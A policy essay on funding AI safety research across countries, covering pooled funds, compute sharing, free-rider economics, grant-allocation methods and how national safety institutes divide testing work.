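In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. Secretary-General António Guterres later proposed a target of $1 billion to $3 billion, and in February 2026 he asked for $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, $3 billion would buy the equivalent of about 94,000 H100 chips, roughly one large gigafactory for all developing countries. Renting existing chips would probably help sooner than building a data centre, because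 many of these countries would wait years for a grid connection.

African governments set a much higher, aspirational target in Kigali in April 2025, when they proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and charitable sources. The most concrete large project that Stanford HAI lists is a commercial "AI factory" that the African company Cassava Technologies is building with Nvidia. In South-East Asia, governments have discussed sharing supercomputers through an ASEAN task force, but companies own the region's big AI sites.

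EuroHPC shows that linking machines is a small part of the cost of a regional pool. Wood lists €60 million for fast connections and €20 million for a common login and scheduling system, compared with about €10 billion for supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027. An African pool could start by buying time on a few existing sites in different countries and offering it through one application process. It would also need an agreement on data laws, because otherwise a Kenyan hospital might not be allowed to use a machine in South Africa.

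In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would be provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. He presented it with a 13-point plan for AI governance that calls for more computing infrastructure and support for developing countries. The announcement included no formula for contributions or votes and no amount of compute that China would share. The organisation could offer time on Chinese chips, which Washington can't license directly. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules, so members that used them might risk losing access to Nvidia chips.

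| Proposal | Owner of the machines | Who pays | Who votes | Who gets access | Money so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory like CERN | The laboratory | Member states | Member states | Its staff and selected outside researchers | €107m for the EU's smaller pilot |
| UN fund | Not settled | Voluntary donors | Not settled | Developing countries | Target of up to $3bn |
| Africa AI Fund | Not settled | Governments, companies, charities | Not settled | African users | Target of $60bn |
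| China's organisation | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Member countries, presumably | No sum in the 2025 announcement |

### Security, scale and free riding

The operator of a shared machine knows its users and can cut them off, as with any rented chips. This is a safeguard against the danger that worries opponents of open access, that the wrong user will train or run something dangerous. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards offshore providers and illegal suppliers. Offering them subsidised time on monitored machines would keep more of their activity open to audit, though Gomes accepts that determined evaders would stay away. Monitoring could also put off companies that don't want a foreign government's laboratory to inspect their work.

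Scale is the strongest objection to using shared public facilities to build leading models. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 50 times what EuroHPC has now. Even a €35 billion laboratory would start years behind and then have to keep buying chips at the pace of the largest companies. But many safety experiments need only a few hundred chips and a good open-weight model, so public pools can do a lot for safety research at their present size if reviewers set aside some computing time for it.

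Members can also split a shared facility across several sites, because every government would like the building, the jobs and the local control. Virkkunen said that the gigafactory plan drew 77 projects for 60 locations when the Commission had expected four or five bidders. The tender limits the splitting by requiring any project spread over several countries to have at least one site of 75,000 H100e. Spreading machines more widely would be fairer to small countries but would make it harder to train one large model.

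A country may also leave others to pay. EuroHPC can partly prevent this by giving machine time only to members and associated countries, and other shared facilities can set similar limits. Published safety findings can't be restricted in this way because they are a global public good. CERN has the same problem but has stayed funded through contributions tied to its members' national income. However, it has never needed €10 billion a year from them, and the United States, which has the most AI companies that could benefit from safety findings, isn't a full member of CERN.

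## Rules for dividing safety research money between countries

When a government pays for a safety finding and publishes it, every other country can use it for free. Each government therefore has a reason to spend little and wait for the others. Companies may also spend too little, because they bear only part of the harm their AI causes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that countries can underinvest in safety even when all of them recognise the shared benefit.

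### How much goes unspent

Suppose that the world's benefit from safety research is 20 times the square root of total spending S, and that three countries receive 50, 30 and 20 percent of it whoever pays:

B = 20√S

When total spending is S, one more unit brings the world a benefit of 10/√S, so the best total is 100, where that benefit equals the unit's cost. The largest country receives only half the benefit, 5/√S, so it stops at 25. At that point another unit would bring the second country 0.6 and the third 0.4, less than the unit costs, so neither pays anything. The world spends a quarter of the best total, and its net benefit is 75 instead of 100.

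Unconditional gifts from the other two countries wouldn't raise total spending, because the largest country would cut its own. If they gave 10, it would spend 15 instead of 25. But if they match its spending one for one, research costs the largest country half as much, and it keeps paying until the total reaches 100. The other two then pay 50 and receive 50 more in benefits, so the largest country gets the entire net gain. If they could choose the rate, they would add only half a unit for each unit it spends.

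So the countries have to bargain. In one possible deal, the other side matches only what the largest country spends above the 25 it would have paid anyway. An extra unit still costs the largest country half as much, so the total is again 100, but now both sides gain 12.5.

| Arrangement | Total spending | Largest country pays | Its net benefit | Net benefit of the other two | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
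| Each decides alone | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Others add half a unit per unit | 56 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 56 | 94 |
| Others match one for one | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One-for-one match above 25 | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 100 |

The last deal is vulnerable because it depends on the 25 that the largest country would have spent without it. That country gains if it persuades the others that it would have spent only 15, or if it cuts its budget before the talks begin. A deal also has to last through changes of government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a 2023 American order that required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government. The order ended when the administration changed.

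Private donors already make conditional offers. The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn promised $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform, if other funders put in $10 million. According to Manifund, he has also offered at least $5 million outright for a prize on inspections between AI laboratories, and up to $5 million more, at one dollar for every two that others give. Nobody can tell how much the other funders would have given without these offers.

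*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a formula called quadratic finance for AI developers within one country. It favors research that many developers want. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and the government pays the difference between that total and the contributions. If ten companies give $1 million each, the project gets $100 million in total, but if one company gives $10 million, the government adds nothing.

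In theory, quadratic funding works perfectly for the three countries. They would choose to give 25, 9 and 4, and the project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots, (5 + 3 + 2)² = 100. But their contributions add up to only 38, and there is no world treasury to pay the other 62. In the 2024 proposal, that money comes from a government insurance programme for AI developers. A donor can also cheat by splitting one gift among ten front organisations, which multiplies the project's funding by ten, though this is harder when the donors must be countries.

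### When other countries don't share the benefit

The example assumes that everyone can use every finding. If each country kept its findings secret, each would have to pay for its own research, and they would spend 25, 9 and 4. Total spending would rise from 25 to 38 while the world's net benefit would fall from 75 to 38, so a larger total budget doesn't necessarily mean that countries are cooperating more.

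Some safety work brings extra benefits to the country that funds it. In a 2026 RAND paper, Brian Jackson argues that a country with good ways to vouch for AI systems could sell more of its own AI abroad. Countries that prepare for AI accidents, for instance by keeping power grids able to run without AI, could gain an advantage over rivals that don't. Governments have selfish reasons to pay for such work, so a shared fund can leave more of it to them.

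Jackson also describes a weakest-link problem that scholars noticed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Businesses hesitated to protect themselves because damage could still reach them through an unprotected neighbour. Similarly, if one careless AI developer can cause an accident that spreads across borders, extra research in careful countries helps only when that developer uses it. A fund might then do more good by helping regulators and developers apply known methods than by paying for new ones.

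*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies safety advances that give their owner little competitive edge, so rivals can share them, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Research on such advances suits shared funding well. Methods for testing models probably qualify. A training technique that makes a model both safer and more useful to customers probably doesn't, and companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

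### The highest return per dollar

Many foundations in this field try to send each dollar where it will do the most good, regardless of country. They often judge this by scale (how much harm the problem could cause), tractability (how far extra money would reduce it) and neglect (how little others already spend). If two problems are equal in scale and tractability, and a 1 percent increase in funding does equal good on both, the next dollar does 20 times as much good on a problem that gets $5 million as on one that gets $100 million.

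When safety research is a global public good, funders should measure neglect by topic, not by country. A lack of safety researchers is not enough reason to fund work in a country, because its people already benefit from research done elsewhere. But a country counts as neglected if the missing work depends on the place, such as testing models in a local language or advising a local regulator, or if it has talented people whom nobody is funding.

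Founders Pledge used a similar approach for its five AI grants in early 2026, looking for gaps around the testing bodies of the EU, Britain and the United States. Its smallest grant, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, which has created a common format for test results. The same model can get different scores on the same test because testers don't record the test conditions. CAISI, the American testing body, has adopted the format, and other countries can use it too.

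Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polling and press work in defence of Britain's AI safety policy. If the AI Security Institute's £240 million budget were at risk, the grant would pay for itself by reducing the chance of losing it by about 1 in 3,000. The grant looks excellent by that standard, but nobody could observe a change that small.

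Break-even analysis of a whole national programme has the same problem. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies the method to a $10 billion American programme. The discussion site Society Speaks (2026) says the study tests whether such an investment could be justified under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The analyst calculates how much good the research would have to do to cover its cost, and readers decide whether that is plausible, so the analyst doesn't have to predict how well the research will work.

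The result depends heavily on the harm in question, as two cases with illustrative numbers (not RAND's) show. A $10 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the same programme needs to lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by only about three in a million. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is possible will approve almost any programme that has some chance of working. The calculation is better for showing that spending is too low than for choosing between projects or countries.

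The Stanford economist Chad Jones has developed a framework for deciding how much to spend on AI safety in total. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* explains it by starting with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car to reduce a small risk of death, and concludes that the world should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does. Jones is now on leave at Anthropic, but he wrote his two papers on the subject before he took the job.

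### Funds open to several countries

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, is the clearest example of a pooled fund. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has grown to £27 million. Besides the partners named earlier, its backers include Australia's institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the practical use of its results and the strength of its team, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, which probably matters most to those who have never written such a proposal. Outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the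 full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, about 7 percent of all applications and 59 percent of the shortlist.

All three projects that the institute describes in detail have leaders in North America. One is at LawZero, the Canadian nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system designed to be safe from the start. Economists from Yale and MIT lead another, on rules and incentives for AI systems, and Stanford researchers lead the third, on making training more predictable. The fund therefore lets public money cross borders, though three examples don't show how the other 57 awards are spread. British taxpayers lose nothing by funding research at Stanford if the findings are public and no British group would have done better work.

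Governments don't always accept that argument. The European Space Agency places contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what it pays in. A similar rule would waste some safety money on weaker proposals, but it could also attract more contributors. In the two-country example at the start, splitting the money evenly when an 80/20 split would be best lowers output by about 5 percent. If the promise of an even split raised the budget by 20 percent, output would be about 4 percent higher than if the original budget were divided in the best way.

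*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a larger pool, an international Safety Project with its own researchers, plenty of compute and access to leading models. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Those rights would give governments a reason to join, since nonmembers could use the published findings too.

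According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a joint international safety research project could spread technology with military uses and lead AI companies to do less safety research themselves. The proposed remedies include joint appointments for company researchers and restrictions on membership, but restricting membership conflicts with the aim of making the project's research recognised worldwide.

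Shared funding could replace private effort, just as the largest country in the three-country example spent less when others gave without conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for public spending on AI assurance, replies that American government funding for biotechnology raised the number of patents without crowding out private investment. But patents let companies profit from what they build on public research, while safety findings are most useful when nobody owns them. Matching conditions are therefore more important for AI safety than the biotechnology example suggests.

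### Letting several evaluators divide the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method that could divide money from several countries without a single committee having to agree. It works in five steps:

1. An applicant asks for a quick early grant. Winning one guarantees a place in the main round.
2. Evaluators read the applications. In 2026 there were twelve, working part-time in three groups called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Each estimates how useful the next dollar would be to a project at different levels of funding.
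3. Software spends each evaluator's budget in small amounts, always on the project that the evaluator rates highest for the next dollar. Evaluators see one another's results, discuss them and change their estimates.
4. The donors decide how much of their money should follow each evaluator's choices, and can adjust the final grants.
5. SFF publishes the recommendations, and the donors pay.

Suppose an evaluator rates the first $100,000 for a group in Nairobi at 10 and the second at 4, and rates the first three $100,000 portions for a Berkeley laboratory at 8, 7 and 6. With $300,000 to spend, the software gives $100,000 to Nairobi and $200,000 to Berkeley. Even if a second evaluator has never heard of the Nairobi group and gives it nothing, the group still gets its $100,000, whereas it could easily get nothing from a committee that needs a majority. The method suits applicants outside the main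 centres, provided that at least one evaluator knows their work.

The 2026 round also exposed some weaknesses. SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track recommended $31.2 million, about half of the total. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended received no funding through the round. The company set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants.

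The method does not limit how much money can go to one theme or country. For example, a donor who wanted more research in Africa or Asia could appoint an evaluator in Nairobi or Singapore with a budget of $2 million, about 3 percent of what SFF recommended in its 2026 round. Lightcone Commons, which has adapted SFF's process, could do the same and aims to run a round every month. It charges donors 5 percent on top of their grants, including 2 percent for the evaluators.

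### Fixed shares, chip taxes and reserved compute

Since 2023, leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have called on companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. No government seems to have adopted that target. In the best-known company pledge, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to its short-lived Superalignment team.

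Requiring each country to spend a fixed share of its AI research budget on safety would mean that those that contribute most to the risk also pay most to reduce it. Small countries with AI budgets of their own could no longer wait for others to pay. But the rule would not determine where the money is spent. Most governments would probably spend it at home, and the United States would then have by far the largest safety budget as well as the largest AI industry.

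The definition of safety matters as much as the percentage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examines National Science Foundation funding for trustworthy AI. Robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual conditions) received about 6 percent, while interpretability (understanding how models reach their answers) and fairness received about 2 percent each. Privacy research rose from 0.1 to about 5 percent. The agency was nearly halfway to a one-third target if all four count as safety, but about a quarter of the way there if only robustness and interpretability count. A government could therefore meet much of a pledge by relabelling work it already funds.

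A tax is harder to relabel. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026). If chips made up 70 percent of the estimated $35.8 billion cost of the Colossus 2 campus, a 1 percent tax on them would have raised about $250 million, more than the British institute's annual budget. If each country taxed the chips on its own territory, the United States would collect about 72 percent of the money and most of Africa almost nothing, so countries would need a second rule for sharing it.

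Governments could also ask for computing power directly. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one percent of them would be 200,000. Renting that many for a year at the price Anthropic paid in 2024 would cost $3.4 billion, about twice what foundations expect to commit in 2026. Researchers anywhere could use them remotely, except Chinese groups restricted by the American limit on remote access.

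Such a large reserve would probably be partly idle at first. If 2,000 researchers shared it, each would have 100 chips all year. Many of them would lack salaries, engineers or a project that needs that many chips. A reserve could start at a tenth of that size and grow when demand exceeds supply. Owners should also be free to sell unbooked hours.

### Who tests what

The international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members. So far, members have mostly divided the work separately for each exercise. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. In another exercise, members checked how safely models answered in different languages, including Swahili. South Korea chose its own topic, promising about $7 million over four years for research on AI-generated content.

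Specialisation between institutes saves money. Ten institutes that each build a full set of cyberattack tests would pay for roughly the same work ten times, and small institutes can't afford the specialists. Local institutes have the advantage in language testing, because Kenya can find Swahili speakers far more easily than Britain can.

Specialisation is risky when a test depends on one institute's access. In September 2026 Britain's institute couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. If the network had relied on Britain alone for cyberattack tests, the other members would have had no results of their own for one of the models where those tests mattered most. At least two institutes should be able to run the most important tests, even though this means paying twice. One of them should be outside the United States, because the US government can cut off every foreign institute at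 once.

Groups outside government duplicate work too. Founders Pledge reports that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations each followed the news and prepared their own response, and some of their public messages contradicted one another. A Founders Pledge grant to Future Matters pays for coordination among about 130 organisations, at roughly $2,300 each.

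### A few strong centres or many small ones

The case for concentrating money is that researchers learn from one another and new ones need experienced supervisors, most of whom are around San Francisco and London. The formula in the two-country example gives a rough estimate of how much concentration this would justify. If research output rises with the square root of funding, it is best to give one country 90 percent of the money when it produces three times as much research as the other from the same amount. Ninety percent is roughly the American share of the large awards listed earlier. A threefold advantage is believable for experiments on leading models, but much less so for theory or policy work, which needs few chips.

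The square root may also understate the advantage of a large centre. If each new researcher makes the others more productive, two half-sized centres could achieve less than a single big one, at least until the big one becomes crowded. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety.

Evidence on the other side is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attempts to narrow the gap in AI research between countries had not succeeded, and that the effect of training programmes and infrastructure in poorer countries remained unclear. Most of those efforts aimed at AI development in general, where the main obstacle is the cost of computing power. That cost is lower for a safety group that studies open models on a few hundred rented chips.

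Resilience is the strongest reason to spread the money. More than half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026 comes mainly from one American couple, and one order in June cut off foreign researchers from two leading models. Founders Pledge says political support for Britain's institute has weakened. In the two-country example, a funder who splits the money 80/20 still has a fifth of the research output if the first country shuts down its programme, instead of none. Spreading the money also adds legitimacy, because an Indian or Brazilian regulator may trust a warning about an American model more if local scientists have checked it.

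These rules do not require a centre in every country. A grant of $1 million a year to each of 100 countries would pay for a handful of people in each, most of them without an experienced supervisor. The same $100 million could give ten regional centres $10 million each, enough to hire senior staff, rent chips and take in researchers from neighbouring countries. The total is only 5 to 7 percent of what foundations expect to commit in 2026.
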